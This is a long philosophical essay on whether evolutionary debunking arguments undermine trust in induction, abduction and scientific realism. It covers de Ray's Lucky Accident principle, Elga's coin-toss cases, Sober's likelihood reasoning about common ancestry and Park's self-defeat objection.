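Two people can agree about every event in human evolution and still disagree about whether to trust induction. The history tells them how people came to have the method, and they need a further principle to get from there to a verdict on whether to rely on it. De Ray's is the Lucky Accident principle:

*A person is not justified in continuing to rely on a method if she believes that its reliability plays no part at all in explaining why she relies on it.*

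De Ray also considers a rival principle, which he rejects. It concerns how easily things could have gone wrong:

*A person is not justified in continuing to rely on a method if she believes that, given its origins, it could easily have been unreliable.*

Philosophers call claims about what could have happened *modal*, so we can call the rival the modal principle. They explain "could easily have" in terms of nearby possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone if a few details had been different.

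Neither principle requires people to explain why a method is reliable before they use it. A gardener might cover her tomatoes on cold nights because frost has killed them before. If she has never wondered why she expects the future to resemble the past, and has no beliefs about the origins of this habit, neither principle gives her a reason to stop relying on it. That could change once she has read some evolutionary biology and formed a view about those origins.

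### Thermometers and scriptures

An obvious objection to the Lucky Accident principle is that people often owe their reliable methods to luck. The owner of a good thermometer was lucky to be born at a time and place where shops sell them, but this gives her no reason to stop using it. De Ray answers that the thermometer's reliability still helps explain why she uses it, since it reached her because the manufacturer followed a reliable design. His principle applies only when a method's reliability contributes nothing to the explanation of why someone uses it.

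In De Ray's contrasting case, a believer takes her religious beliefs from a scripture. She then learns that her community came to accept it through complex social and historical processes in which its reliability about God played no part. De Ray thinks she should stop relying on it. A supporter of the modal principle can agree, but on the different ground that such processes could easily have produced a scripture full of errors.

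De Ray therefore changes the story to separate the two principles. A corrupt ruling class wrote the scripture to control its subjects, and was so unimaginative that it would hardly have written anything else. What it wrote happens to be true. The scripture could not easily have been unreliable, so the modal principle gives the believer no reason to stop trusting it. But if she knows who wrote it and why, it still seems wrong for her to keep trusting it. De Ray borrows an example from the philosopher Lackey to show that an outcome can be lucky even if it was hard to avoid. One person buries treasure, and another finds it while planting a bush in the same place. Even if each of them was almost bound to choose that place, the discovery is still a coincidence.

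The story of the unimaginative authors is a convincing objection to the modal principle. The believer's knowledge of them shows that she would have had much the same beliefs in nearby worlds, but not that those beliefs are true in any world, including this one. Someone who had inherited equally fixed but false beliefs could reason in the same way. The principle also seems too strict in other cases. Suppose the machine that made your thermometer broke down soon afterwards and ruined the next hundred. Yours could easily have been faulty too, but if the shop tested it and found it accurate, you have no reason to stop using it.

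By-product replies, such as Talbott's suggestion about good learners, satisfy the modal principle but not the Lucky Accident principle. Suppose selection was almost bound to produce good learners, and good learners are almost bound to be reliable about atoms once they study them. Then people could not easily have been unreliable about atoms, but this reliability did nothing to spread the ability to learn. De Ray concludes that these replies fail, because the scripture's reliability could also be a likely by-product of its usefulness to the ruling class.

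This conclusion is too quick. Suppose a manufacturer tests thermometers between 0 and 40 degrees and sells only the accurate ones, and you use yours in water at 60 degrees. The manufacturer didn't select it for accuracy at 60 degrees. But mercury expands almost evenly over the whole range, which explains both why the thermometer passed its tests and why it is accurate in the hot water. Nothing similar connects the rulers' wish for obedience with the truth about God. If some feature of human learning explains why it works on both berries and atoms, then its reliability about atoms is not a mere accident, even if it is a by-product. Talbott would still have to say what that feature is.

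It also matters how one describes the method. The reliability of "using this thermometer" helps to explain why you have it, but the reliability of "using this thermometer above 40 degrees" does not. The gardener's expectations about frost are safe on either principle, provided Quine was right about what selection favoured. It is less clear whether a physicist is safe in inferring from tested electrons to untested ones. She could say she is using induction, which people have partly because it was reliable. De Ray could describe her method more narrowly, as induction about particles, and deny that its reliability explains anything about her. His principle needs a rule for choosing between these descriptions.

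### A coin toss before birth

Elga (2008) argues in *Lucky to be rational* that a person can sometimes be justified in relying on a method she believes she has by pure luck. In one of his examples, a scholar chooses between Harvard and Oxford by tossing a coin. He goes to Oxford, where he comes to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean, and synthetic ones. He then learns that at Harvard he would have rejected the distinction on the same evidence. Elga thinks that whether the scholar should now be less confident depends on how Oxford influenced him.

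Perhaps both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, and students violate them by deferring too much to the local experts. In that case the scholar should be less confident, for the same reason as a pilot flying very high. Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement without her noticing. If she works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and then sees her altitude, she should become much less sure of her conclusion, even if she made no mistake.

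Koon thinks that evolutionary debunking depends on a *calibrationist* view of evidence about our own reliability, on which people should match their confidence in a judgement to how reliable they can independently expect that judgement to be. Suppose pilots flying at a certain altitude get a type of calculation right six times in ten. On this view, a pilot who does such a calculation at that altitude should be about 60 per cent confident in her answer, however obvious each step seems to her. This view is hard to apply to induction as a whole, because we would need induction to infer its future reliability from its past record.

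Alternatively, the two universities might teach different standards, and their students might apply them perfectly. Elga thinks the scholar then has no new reason for doubt, since he has not violated his own standards. He may still find the coin toss unsettling, because somebody's standards must be wrong and he has no independent reason to think that his are right. But some coherent sets of standards are wrong regardless of the coin toss, and nobody has an independent reason to think that her own are right. Elga concludes that the coin toss draws attention to a general sceptical problem without making it worse.

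He adds that it would be absurd to forbid people from ever saying "I got lucky" about their judgements. A person clearly could discover that a coin toss had determined how she would make her judgements. In another of his examples, Jill's parents tossed a coin when she was a baby, and then gave her a treatment that made arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive. They could show her a video of themselves doing it. But if no reasonable person could stand by her judgements while believing that this had happened to her, then no reasonable person could ever discover that it had.

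This argument is not very strong in Jill's case, but it is much stronger for induction. Jill could suspend judgement about God and still believe in the coin toss, because the treatment did not affect how she assesses videos. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, discusses a *counterinductivist*, who expects the unobserved to be unlike the observed, and credits the case to Elga and Greco. Suppose a coin toss before Ann's birth determined whether she would reason inductively or counterinductively, and she turned out to reason inductively. If she learns about the toss from a video or a newspaper, she has to trust it because such sources have been accurate before. If she then gave up induction, she would have no reason to believe in the toss. So Ann cannot take a neutral position as Jill can, and it seems reasonable for her to conclude that she was lucky and keep reasoning inductively.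 On this view the gardener may do the same, even if natural selection was no more likely than a coin toss to produce reliable reasoning.

In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Schechter replies that Elga has overlooked a connection between justification and explanation. He imagines believing that God gave him one of many coherent sets of standards, only one of which is correct. In one version, God chose the correct set out of benevolence, and in the other, God chose a set by tossing a coin many times. Schechter would find the coin tosses far more unsettling, although in both versions he knows there are other coherent sets and has no independent evidence for his own. He thinks this is because God's benevolence would explain why he has the correct standards. He gives a similar pair of cases about evolution, in which selection either did or did not favour having correct standards.

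Schechter holds that some facts, such as people's reliability about a subject, are so striking that a theory is worse for treating them as accidents. Someone who learns that her reliability is at best an accident can respond by doubting that it is an accident, doubting that it is striking, or becoming less confident that she is reliable. Schechter thinks there is often some pressure to do all three. He thinks our most fundamental rules of reasoning may be an exception, because our rules determine how confident we should be in anything, and it may be impossible to follow a rule that requires us not to trust it fully. He finds this argument hard to reject but doesn't endorse it.

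The pressure he describes comes from a preference for theories that explain striking facts, which is part of abduction. Og, de Ray's caveman, expects patterns but not explanations for them, so he would not be troubled to learn that his reliability had no explanation. Only someone who already reasons abductively would have this reason to doubt her abductions, which is awkward for debunkers of abduction.

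The gardener does fairly well on Schechter's view. She can say that selection favoured people who generalised successfully about things like frost. She relies on induction in accepting this explanation, but Schechter requires only that it be good by her own standards. If she came to believe that there was no such explanation, she should become less confident in induction, unless it is one of the fundamental rules that she cannot rationally doubt.

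Boucher proposes instead that common sense is justified before anyone explains its success. This approach is called Moorean after G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he had hands than of any sceptic's premises. Evolution then explains why our thinking fits the world so well. On this view, if the biology turned out to be wrong, the gardener would lose an explanation but keep her justification.

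### Setting aside everything in question

The demand for independent evidence may be a mistake. If someone asks the gardener why she expects frost to kill her tomatoes, she will say that it killed them last year. Her answer gives both a cause of her belief and evidence for it. White makes the same point about his belief that a friend's baby is a boy. He remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which explains the belief and also supports it. A debunker who wants to discuss only causes is asking people to set aside some of their evidence, and needs to say how much.

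In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova (2020) presents moral debunkers with a dilemma: either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we have a reason but can correct ourselves. She also concludes that nobody can learn, from a neutral stance on a subject, that they are probably mistaken about it.

The dilemma is easy to adapt to induction. If the gardener must set aside every belief that depends on induction, she knows nothing about evolution or how often people's predictions fail, so she has no basis for judging induction unreliable. If she may keep some of those beliefs, she can compare her predictions with what happened. Suppose she finds that she gave up on a variety of tomato after one bad summer, and that it usually does well in other gardens. She has discovered that she generalises too quickly from small samples, and she can remedy this by collecting more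 cases. White similarly opposes the idea that people must abandon a judgement whenever they get evidence against their ability to assess the evidence.

Koon's Pete rightly stops trusting his black box although he knows nothing about what it is supposed to detect. He relies on a rule he learned by induction, that things made for one purpose seldom work for another. He could not use this rule against induction as a whole, so his case does not refute Vavova's conclusion when it is applied to induction. The dilemma is therefore stronger for induction than for morality, where a debunker can use facts about evolution without assuming any moral beliefs.

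The defence against debunking is weaker for abduction about things that nobody can observe. A debunker can set these abductions aside and keep everything she has learned by induction from observed cases, including much about human psychology and the conditions in which people make mistakes. That knowledge could give her a reason to doubt the abductions. But when two explanations predict the same results, she could not correct herself by looking. If she has good grounds for doubt here, her only option may be to suspend judgement.

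### Methods that people cannot do without

David Enoch and Joshua Schechter argue in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* (2008) that people are justified in using some methods because they need them. On their view, a rational person cannot simply give up certain projects, such as understanding the world around her. Roughly, she is justified in using a method if it could allow her to succeed in such a project and she would have no chance of succeeding if the method did not work.

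Their idea comes from Hans Reichenbach's work on induction. Reichenbach argued that if we can find out by any method how often something happens in the long run, we can find out by induction. A person trapped in a cave with only one passage should follow it, even with no evidence that it leads out. Similarly, the gardener may rely on induction because she has to form expectations somehow, and no other method will help her if induction fails.

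The cave also suggests an objection. The trapped person has a good reason to crawl along the passage, but not to believe that it leads out. Enoch and Schechter make the much stronger claim that methods justified in their way produce justified beliefs, and it isn't obvious that needing a method could justify the beliefs it produces.

Their proposal also leaves many forms of induction to choose from. All the Carnapian λ rules that Douven simulated eventually approach the true frequency, if there is one. If λ is 1,000, a reasoner who has seen one of two possible results eight times in ten will put its probability at 508/1,010, or about 0.50. After seeing it 800,000 times in a million observations, she will put it at about 0.80. The gardener would lose her tomatoes every year of her life if she learned this slowly. The proposal faces a further difficulty with abduction, because van Fraassen could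 deny that rationality requires anyone to understand what lies behind the things people can observe. He could pursue only accurate predictions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, is less worried about finding a foundation. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), he treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question and answers it with the best reasoning and evidence he has, including what he knows about how evolution produced brains and what goes wrong with them. He admits that this is a loop, since he has to use his brain to assess his brain. But he distinguishes it from an argument that merely assumes its conclusion, because people who examine their own reasoning can find faults in it and change how they think.

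Yudkowsky raises the main objection himself. There could be creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. If someone asks why they keep using this method after a hundred failed predictions, they can answer that it has never worked before, so it will probably work next time. They endorse their own reasoning just as he endorses his. Yudkowsky accepts that he could not argue them out of it, but he doesn't think this gives him a reason to adopt their method.

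The objection does show that endorsing your own method is not, by itself, evidence that it works. But Lipton's test still shows a difference between these creatures and the gardener. She would begin to doubt her method if a hundred of its predictions failed, while the counterinductivists would begin to doubt theirs only if it succeeded. So both methods can lead their users to doubt them, but only hers does so when something is wrong. The counterinductivists could reject this comparison, since they don't think past failures are a bad sign for the future. On Yudkowsky's view, the gardener can use induction to examine and improve her inductions, and can trust the results, but she should not expect an argument that would persuade every possible mind.

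### The debunkers' own norms

So far the dispute has been about when people ought to trust a method. The philosopher Sharon Street asks what makes it true that they ought to. *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009) extends her evolutionary argument against moral realism to *epistemic reasons*, which are considerations that count in favour of believing something. The gardener takes last year's frost damage as a reason to expect damage this year. A realist about epistemic reasons thinks last year's damage is a reason to expect this whatever anyone's attitudes are.

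Street poses a dilemma for realists, who hold that some facts about reasons are independent of anyone's attitudes. If selection had nothing to do with these facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had come to recognise them. Realists could say instead that selection favoured people who could recognise them, but Street argues that there is a simpler explanation. People who treated past frosts as a guide to future ones did better because frost kept killing plants, and this explanation is not improved by adding that past frosts were also, independently of anyone's attitudes, a *reason* to expect more. Street concludes that facts about reasons ultimately depend on our attitudes.

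This need not worry the gardener much. Her attitudes do not affect whether frost kills tomatoes or what proportion of her predictions come true. If Street is right, the gardener can therefore go on regarding induction as reliable and as something she has reason to use. Counterinductivists will lose their tomatoes, but if their attitudes are perfectly coherent, she would not be able to say that they are wrong about what they have reason to believe.

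Debunkers conclude that certain beliefs are *unjustified*, which is itself a claim about what people ought to believe. Kyriacou argues in *Are Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Self-Debunking?* that if evolution discredits normative facts in general, it also discredits facts about justification. It would then not be a fact that anyone's moral beliefs are unjustified, or that belief in evolution is justified. He makes this argument only on the assumption that epistemic facts, if there are any, cannot be reduced to other kinds of facts.

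A debunker could reject this assumption. Kyriacou mentions Heathwood's proposal that a belief's being reasonable is the same thing as its being probable given the evidence, which would make reasonableness a descriptive matter that evolution does not affect. Or the debunker could follow Street and say that people in some sense construct epistemic facts. Kyriacou asks why anyone should accept the authority of constructed facts when people could have constructed different ones. He does not claim to refute either reply, and concludes only that debunkers need to say which view of epistemic facts they hold.

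His argument does not directly affect de Ray or Graber and Golemon, who never deny that there are facts about justification. But the Lucky Accident principle is a norm too, and de Ray supports it mainly by appealing to our intuitions about the scripture. Perhaps people find the principle compelling partly because it is correct, since those who distrusted rumours from uninformed sources would have been harder to deceive. But this would show only that the intuition is reliable for rumours and similar everyday sources. De Ray applies the principle to metaphysical intuitions about the whole universe, so he extends a judgement from familiar cases to very remote ones, which he says realists cannot safely do.

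## Whether a debunking argument can spare the theory of evolution

A debunker who distrusts a way of reasoning because of its evolutionary history needs some reason to believe that history. Golemon and Graber think she must first find a target that is neither too broad nor too narrow. If people used an unreliable method for nearly everything, natural selection would probably have eliminated it, since, as Fales argued, no general procedure turns false beliefs into reliably successful action. She may well be right if she attacks something narrower, like the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. But scientific realists would lose nothing, because no scientific theory depends on that fallacy.

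Golemon and Graber think their own argument avoids both problems because it targets only the use of theoretical virtues in science. It does not challenge the everyday use of these virtues, so it does not require our ancestors to have been wrong about almost everything. But they say it would be miraculous if the virtues were also reliable in "physics or biology".

The mention of biology causes trouble because the theory of evolution is part of biology. If biologists chose that theory for its simplicity, the argument discredits the theory it relies on for its account of human origins. A target can therefore satisfy both of Golemon and Graber's conditions and still include something the case for evolution needs.

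Debunkers could reply that their conclusion is conditional on a wholly naturalistic account of human origins, and that people can accept it without believing the account. But then the argument challenges only people who believe both the account and realism. A debunker who wants to say outright that simplicity is a bad guide in science has to show that biologists had reasons other than simplicity for accepting evolution.

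### What a useless notch shows about ancestry

The theory of evolution has two main parts. One is common ancestry, the claim that all living things descend from one or a few original ancestors. The other is natural selection, which explains why the descendants differ and why their features suit their surroundings. Elliott Sober has used the *law of likelihood* to study the evidence for common ancestry. The law, as Sober (2017) states it in *Darwin's phylogenetic reasoning*, is that an observation O favours hypothesis X over hypothesis Y precisely when P(O | X) is greater than P(O | Y).

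Suppose that two species of beetle have the same notch in their wing cases. The notch is neutral, meaning that it neither helps nor harms them, and any given lineage has a probability of 0.01 of acquiring it. Suppose also that inheritance is perfect, so descendants always keep what their ancestors had. If the two species have a common ancestor, only that ancestor had to acquire the notch. If they have separate ancestors, it had to appear twice:

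P(both have the notch | common ancestry) = 0.01

P(both have the notch | separate ancestry) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The match is 100 times more probable if the beetles have a common ancestor. Suppose both species are also brown, and brown is such good camouflage that any lineage has a 0.9 probability of acquiring it. The probability that both are brown is 0.9 if they have a common ancestor and 0.81 if they don't, a ratio of only about 1.1. In general, a trait of probability p gives a ratio of p/p², or 1/p. It would take 44 independent traits like the brown colour to provide as much evidence as the one useless notch.

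Darwin wrote in the *Origin of Species* that adaptive similarities are "almost valueless" as evidence of common ancestry. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, think this is reasonable for some adaptive similarities but not others. The genetic code may be an exception. Every organism needs some code, but if many codes would have worked equally well, separate origins would probably have produced different ones. *The common ancestry of life* counts the universality of the code as strong evidence for common ancestry, along with about 100 genes that nearly all cellular life shares.

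Inheritance is imperfect, which weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. Suppose each beetle lineage has a 0.5 chance of having changed so much since the common ancestor that its probability of having the notch is back to 0.01, whether or not the ancestor had it. The chance that neither lineage has changed this much is then 0.25. Under common ancestry, the probability that both have the notch becomes 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.0001, or about 0.0026, which is still nearly 26 times the probability under separate ancestry.

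In this comparison, it matters that common ancestry requires fewer ancestors only because one improbable event is more likely than two. The biologist never says that common ancestry is better because it is simpler. She does rely on induction, for instance when she uses the species she has examined to estimate how often notches appear. She also assumes that separate lineages acquire notches independently. According to *Evidence and Evolution* (2010), a review of Sober's book of the same name, Sober accepts that his assumptions do not follow from the axioms of probability. They are claims about the world, which biologists have to support by observation.

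The law of likelihood also does not determine what someone should believe. Someone who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against common ancestry should still put them at 10 to 1 against after learning about the notch. A second, independent match of the same kind would bring the odds to 10 to 1 in favour. Someone who has no idea what odds to start with can say which hypothesis the evidence favours, but not how probable either is.

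### A rival that predicts the same data

An opponent of common ancestry can now propose that a designer made the two beetles separately and wanted both to have the notch. This hypothesis gives the match a probability of 1, so by the law of likelihood, the match favours it over common ancestry by 100 to 1. Finding more matches won't help the biologist, because the opponent can say the designer wanted those too.

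If the biologist replies that her opponent's hypothesis is too complicated, she relies on the preference that Graber and Golemon attack. But she can instead use Norton's idea of an evidential debt, from *The Material Theory of Induction*. Her opponent has assumed something about the designer's wishes without evidence. Suppose the designer could have given each beetle any of 100 markings, and we have no reason to think the designer preferred any combination. There are 10,000 combinations, so the claim that the designer wanted a notch on both beetles gets only a ten-thousandth of whatever probability we give to there being such a designer. The opponent has moved the improbability from the data into his hypothesis, so overall it predicts the match no better than separate ancestry did.

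This reply assumes that all combinations are equally likely, though it doesn't mention simplicity. The opponent might think that designers like to reuse their ideas. If a designer uses the same marking for both beetles half the time, and otherwise chooses the markings independently, the probability of two notches is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0001, or about 0.005. Common ancestry then makes two notches only about twice as probable as design does. The biologist can look for similarities that no sensible designer would repeat, but her opponent can revise his view of what is sensible. At the extreme, he might say that the world began last year with fossils and false memories already in place, which would predict everything we observe.

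At some point, then, the biologist has to give some hypotheses a low probability before looking at the evidence. So does the gemmologist choosing between "green" and "grue", and so does anyone else who learns from experience. A debunker therefore cannot keep the theory of evolution while rejecting every preference among hypotheses that doesn't come from the data.

She might still reject some of them. A hunter who finds fresh tracks expects a deer, not a person faking tracks with a carved hoof, and he often finds out whether he was right. A palaeontologist who infers an animal from its bones similarly prefers hypotheses that nobody has adjusted to fit the evidence. If we call this a preference for simplicity, it is a broad one, and natural selection would have tended to keep it reliable. When two theories of matter predict the same observations, preferring the one that postulates fewer unseen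 things is a different preference. A debunker of simplicity can attack this second preference without attacking the first.

### From ancestry to selection

A debunker needs to know what selection favoured to judge whether induction spread because it was reliable. She can't work this out just from the fact that humans and frogs descend from the same animals. Sober (2009), in *Did Darwin write the Origin backwards?*, argues that common ancestry comes first in the order of evidence, because biologists can argue for it without assuming selection but often assume it when they argue about selection. For example, one reason to think that noise favoured leg-waving as a signal in frogs is that it evolved several times in noisy streams, and biologists need a family tree to count how many times it did.

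In *Backwards in Retrospect*, Lewens doubts that Darwin reasoned from family trees as often as Sober suggests. He thinks we can understand the structure of the *Origin* if we read its argument as an inference to the best explanation. Lewens may well be right about Darwin, but a biologist today can defend common ancestry by comparing likelihoods even if Darwin argued differently.

Abduction is harder to avoid when explaining how the human mind evolved. Breeders and doctors can watch selection change pigeons and bacteria, but nobody watched it shape human reasoning. Biologists also have few comparisons to make, because only one living species does science, whereas leg-waving evolved several times. They have to ask which account best explains the mind that humans now have. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom Jiménez-Rolland quotes, complains that debunkers describe the capacity vaguely and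 say virtually nothing about the environments in which it evolved.

Rejecting all abduction would therefore hurt the debunker more than it would hurt most biologists. A biologist could keep common ancestry and much of what she knows about selection in living populations, but the debunker would lose the premise she most needs, that reliability played no part in the spread of some habit of thought.

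### Errors that experiments can expose

She could avoid these difficulties by targeting a specific habit that biologists can do without. Psychologists have found several. In *The Hot Hand Phenomenon as a Cognitive Adaptation to Clumped Resources* (2009), Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett studied the expectation of streaks, the opposite of the gambler's fallacy. American students and Shuar people, who hunt and garden in the Amazon, played computer games in which they predicted hits and misses in coin tosses and in searches for fruit and other things. The sequences were all random, so a hit did not make another hit more likely. Both groups still expected streaks in every game, though the students did so less with coins.

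Wilke and Barrett suggest that people evolved to expect streaks because useful things in nature come in clumps. Suppose that half of all bushes have fruit, and that the next bush matches the last one 70 per cent of the time, whether the last one had fruit or was empty. A forager who expects each bush to match the last will be right 70 per cent of the time. One who thinks the bushes are independent can only guess, and will be right half the time. If the bushes really are independent, both will be right half the time. Expecting streaks therefore improves predictions where there are clumps and doesn't make them worse where there are none.

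In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge whether explanations were true or false. Some explanations wrongly appealed to a purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Scientists who had to answer within a few seconds accepted more of these mistaken explanations than those who could take their time. The hurried scientists still did well on the control questions, so they were not simply guessing.

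A debunker can reject the habits of expecting streaks and of explaining things by their purpose without undermining the theory of evolution. Biologists use statistical tests to find out whether a sequence is random, so they don't have to assume that it contains streaks. The habit of explaining things by their purpose makes natural selection harder to accept, since Darwin explained how organisms could come to look designed without a designer.

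But the evolutionary story adds very little to the case that these people are mistaken. Because Wilke and Barrett had programmed the computer, they knew that their subjects were wrong to expect streaks. The subjects would be just as wrong if children learned to expect streaks by picking berries and selection had nothing to do with it. The same is true of the scientists. Botanists don't need to know why people are inclined to believe that trees produce oxygen for the sake of animals in order to show that the belief is false.

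The story also suggests that people should trust their expectation of streaks when they look for mushrooms and distrust it in a casino. Advice about when to use a habit is more helpful than a general reason to give it up. The story might explain, too, why the students still expected streaks in coin tosses, despite having far more experience of coins than the Shuar.

Debunkers of science lack the independent evidence of error that made the evolutionary story believable in the case of streaks, because no experimenter can program the fundamental particles and then check whether physicists have guessed correctly. The whole case against the physicists' judgement would have to rest on the evolutionary story. Kelemen's results give the debunkers some support, because they show that an explanation can appeal to trained scientists and still be wrong. But the scientists who had time to think rejected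 more of the bad explanations, and physicists do not usually choose their theories in a few seconds.

### Distrusting the armchair

Another way to narrow the target is by subject. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross attack philosophers who rely on intuition to work out the fundamental nature of the universe. They say that skill at inferring what distant parts of the universe are like was "of no relevance to our ancestors' reproductive fitness". They exempt science, which they argue has been far more successful than armchair metaphysics.

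This argument spares the theory of evolution quite easily, because biologists did not arrive at the theory by consulting their intuitions. The theory also conflicts with the common intuition that each species has a fixed essence. Physicists have overruled intuition too, since the standard theory of radioactive decay gives no cause for why one atom decays today and an identical one decays next year, although many people feel that there must be one.

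De Ray objected that trusting science because of its success already requires abduction. But Ladyman and Ross might expect its record of correct predictions to continue without asking what explains it. That would be enough to trust what scientists say about eclipses but not about quarks. Even so, the argument can hardly threaten realists, who never claimed that armchair metaphysics was reliable. It is too narrow by Golemon and Graber's standard.

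Norton's theory of induction would make it difficult to attack a method at all. He thinks that no rule of induction holds everywhere, and that facts about the subject justify each inference. A chemist who has melted a few samples of a pure element can infer that other samples will melt at the same temperature, because samples of an element are alike in this respect. An inference of the same form about wax would be a bad one, because different waxes are different mixtures.

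Norton says the same about abduction. In 1964, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found a residual noise in their radio antenna that turned out to be thermal radiation from space, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Big Bang cosmologists could explain it as the cooled remains of the early universe's heat, whereas steady-state cosmologists had no comparably strong explanation. Norton thinks the failure of the rivals supported the Big Bang without the further assumption that good explanations tend to be true.

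A debunker needs to target a method that has an origin and some degree of reliability. If Norton is right, neither "induction" nor "abduction" has a single degree of reliability, so she has to assess inferences one at a time. She could then spare the theory of evolution in principle, because the facts that support it, such as how closely offspring resemble their parents, are different from the facts that support particle physics. But her evolutionary premises would no longer give her argument much support. People may have inherited a habit of generalising from samples, but they had to discover that elements are more uniform than waxes.

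This advantage comes with two problems. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by making other inductions, which need further facts to support them, and so on. And if the debunker attacks the assumption that nobody has overlooked a better theory, her attack applies to evolutionary biology too.

### Using the theory without believing it

The debunker may not have to believe the theory of evolution. She could assume it only to show that her opponent's beliefs conflict, as the global sceptic did. Jiménez-Rolland calls this strategy "naturalised scepticism". But the debunker's opponent can again choose which of his beliefs to give up.

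Van Fraassen offers her a better option in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he argues that a scientist can accept a theory without believing that it is true. The scientist need only believe that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything it says about observable things is true. He counts a thing as observable if people would see it under suitable circumstances, even if nobody ever does. Dinosaurs are therefore observable, although they died out long before there were people.

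Most of the evolutionary history that debunkers use is about observable things. A follower of van Fraassen can believe that early humans existed, that some of them ran away from tigers, and that those who did left more children, all without believing in DNA molecules. So she can accept de Ray's claim that Og the empiricist caveman would have left as many descendants as his neighbour, and use it to attack the inference from observations to electrons. Unlike someone who only assumes the theory for the sake of argument, she has a reason to think her premises are true.

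A critic might object that inferring a dinosaur from a bone is the same kind of reasoning as inferring an electron from a trail in a cloud chamber. But the debunker can infer the dinosaur without abduction. The many skeletons whose origins people have observed all came from animals, so she can expect that other skeletons did too. She can also support common ancestry by comparing likelihoods. The law of likelihood doesn't depend on whether facts have explanations, so even Og could conclude that the two beetles have a common ancestor.

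She still has to dismiss the idea that the world began last year. She can only do that by relying on the same kind of preference that everyone needs for induction, which gives her a reason not to debunk that preference.

### De Ray's Darwinian dilemma

De Ray sums up his argument as a dilemma for scientific realists. A realist who rejects the theory of evolution rejects one of our best theories, so he is no longer a realist. A realist who accepts it must, if de Ray is right, distrust his innate metaphysical intuitions and so stop believing that facts generally have explanations. Without this belief he can't use abduction to support realism, so he too must give up realism.

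De Ray concludes that realism is incoherent, not that evolution is true or false. He thinks this incoherence explains why an evolutionary argument against science looks self-defeating. He admits that only fairly thoroughgoing anti-realists can use the argument. Anjan Chakravartty, for example, believes in the properties that scientists can detect but not in the others that their theories mention. Someone with this moderate view may still be committed to the theory of evolution, in which case the argument would apply to him too. But it wouldn't apply to someone like Arthur Fine, who agrees that electrons have negative charge but declines to say whether this describes a reality behind the phenomena.

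The dilemma may not affect all realists either. Uyar, in *Scientific realism VIS-À-VIS the evolutionary debunking argument*, argues that it works against structural realists, who believe what theories say about the structure of the world, but not against entity realists. An entity realist typically believes in electrons because physicists can use them to do other things, even if current theories about electrons are wrong. This may protect the belief in electrons, but it helps less with evolution, because nobody can use an extinct ancestor in this way.

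A thoroughgoing rejection of abduction creates a difficulty that de Ray does not mention. The Lucky Accident principle concerns what *explains* a person's reliance on a method. Someone who, like Og, thinks that nothing explains the patterns in experience must believe that reliability explains nothing about her use of any method, including induction. Under the principle, she should then stop reasoning altogether. If she merely has no opinion about explanations, she lacks the belief that the principle requires, so it does not apply to her. Either way, she cannot use the principle to reject abduction while keeping induction.

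She could understand "explains" in a weaker sense, as a claim about patterns, namely that people would have ended up with the method even if it had been unreliable. Van Fraassen might accept that, because he thinks explanations answer practical questions and need not describe anything hidden. But realists could then use the same weaker sense when they say that facts generally have explanations. Og would agree with them, because he also expects events to fit into patterns, and selection clearly favoured this expectation. De Ray needs "explains" to mean more when he describes what realists believe than when an anti-realist applies his principle.

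The dilemma therefore works best as an argument against realists on their own terms. But realists can keep both evolution and realism if they reject the Lucky Accident principle, deny that abduction depends on an innate intuition, or deny that selection favored the intuition whether or not it was true. These three claims are philosophical or speculative, and the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for evolution, so a realist who has to give something up would be sensible to start with one of them.

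### Whether it is impossible in principle

The South Korean philosopher Seungbae Park thinks that no argument of this kind could succeed. Jiménez-Rolland quotes his claim, from Park (2025), in *Induction, Science, and Morality*, that it is impossible in principle to discredit scientific realism with a debunking argument. Park, in *Problems with Using Evolutionary Theory in Philosophy*, gives two reasons for thinking that evolutionary debunkers defeat themselves:

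1. If their arguments are correct, scientific beliefs are unwarranted. The theory of evolution is one of these beliefs, so the arguments rest on an unwarranted theory.
2. If their arguments are correct, the theory of evolution must be warranted. But other theories have equally good evidence, so they are warranted too, and the arguments are incorrect.

The first reason works against anyone who cites evolution to assert that all scientific theories are unwarranted. It doesn't work against someone who assumes the theory of evolution to expose a conflict in the realist's views, or against a follower of van Fraassen, who believes only the theory's claims about observable things. Park has tried to rule out the second exception, arguing in an earlier paper that an evolutionary account of why science succeeds would be neither true nor empirically adequate if the *pessimistic induction* were right.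 This is the argument that scientists will probably discard today's theories, as they have discarded many successful theories before. But a debunker doesn't have to accept it, and de Ray's argument doesn't depend on it.

The second reason is more interesting because it would rule out any exception for evolution. Park says there is no relevant difference in evidence between evolution and theories such as the kinetic theory of heat and special relativity. Evolution explains biological phenomena, just as the kinetic theory explains the behaviour of heat and special relativity explains the behaviour of fast-moving objects.

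Special relativity is a poor example, because the usual case for preferring it to Lorentz's aether theory relies on simplicity. A person who distrusted simplicity as a guide to truth would have to suspend judgement between Einstein and Lorentz. She would still have a reason to believe in common ancestry, because common ancestry and separate ancestry give different probabilities to the notch in the beetles' wing cases.

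Park's claim is therefore too strong. A debunker can doubt some parts of science for evolutionary reasons and keep the theory of evolution. But Park is right about most of the ambitious debunking arguments, and the debunker can safely doubt only small parts of science, mainly choices between theories that agree about everything observable. To show that these choices are unjustified, she would still have to establish that our preferences evolved for reasons unconnected with truth in such cases, and that this matters.

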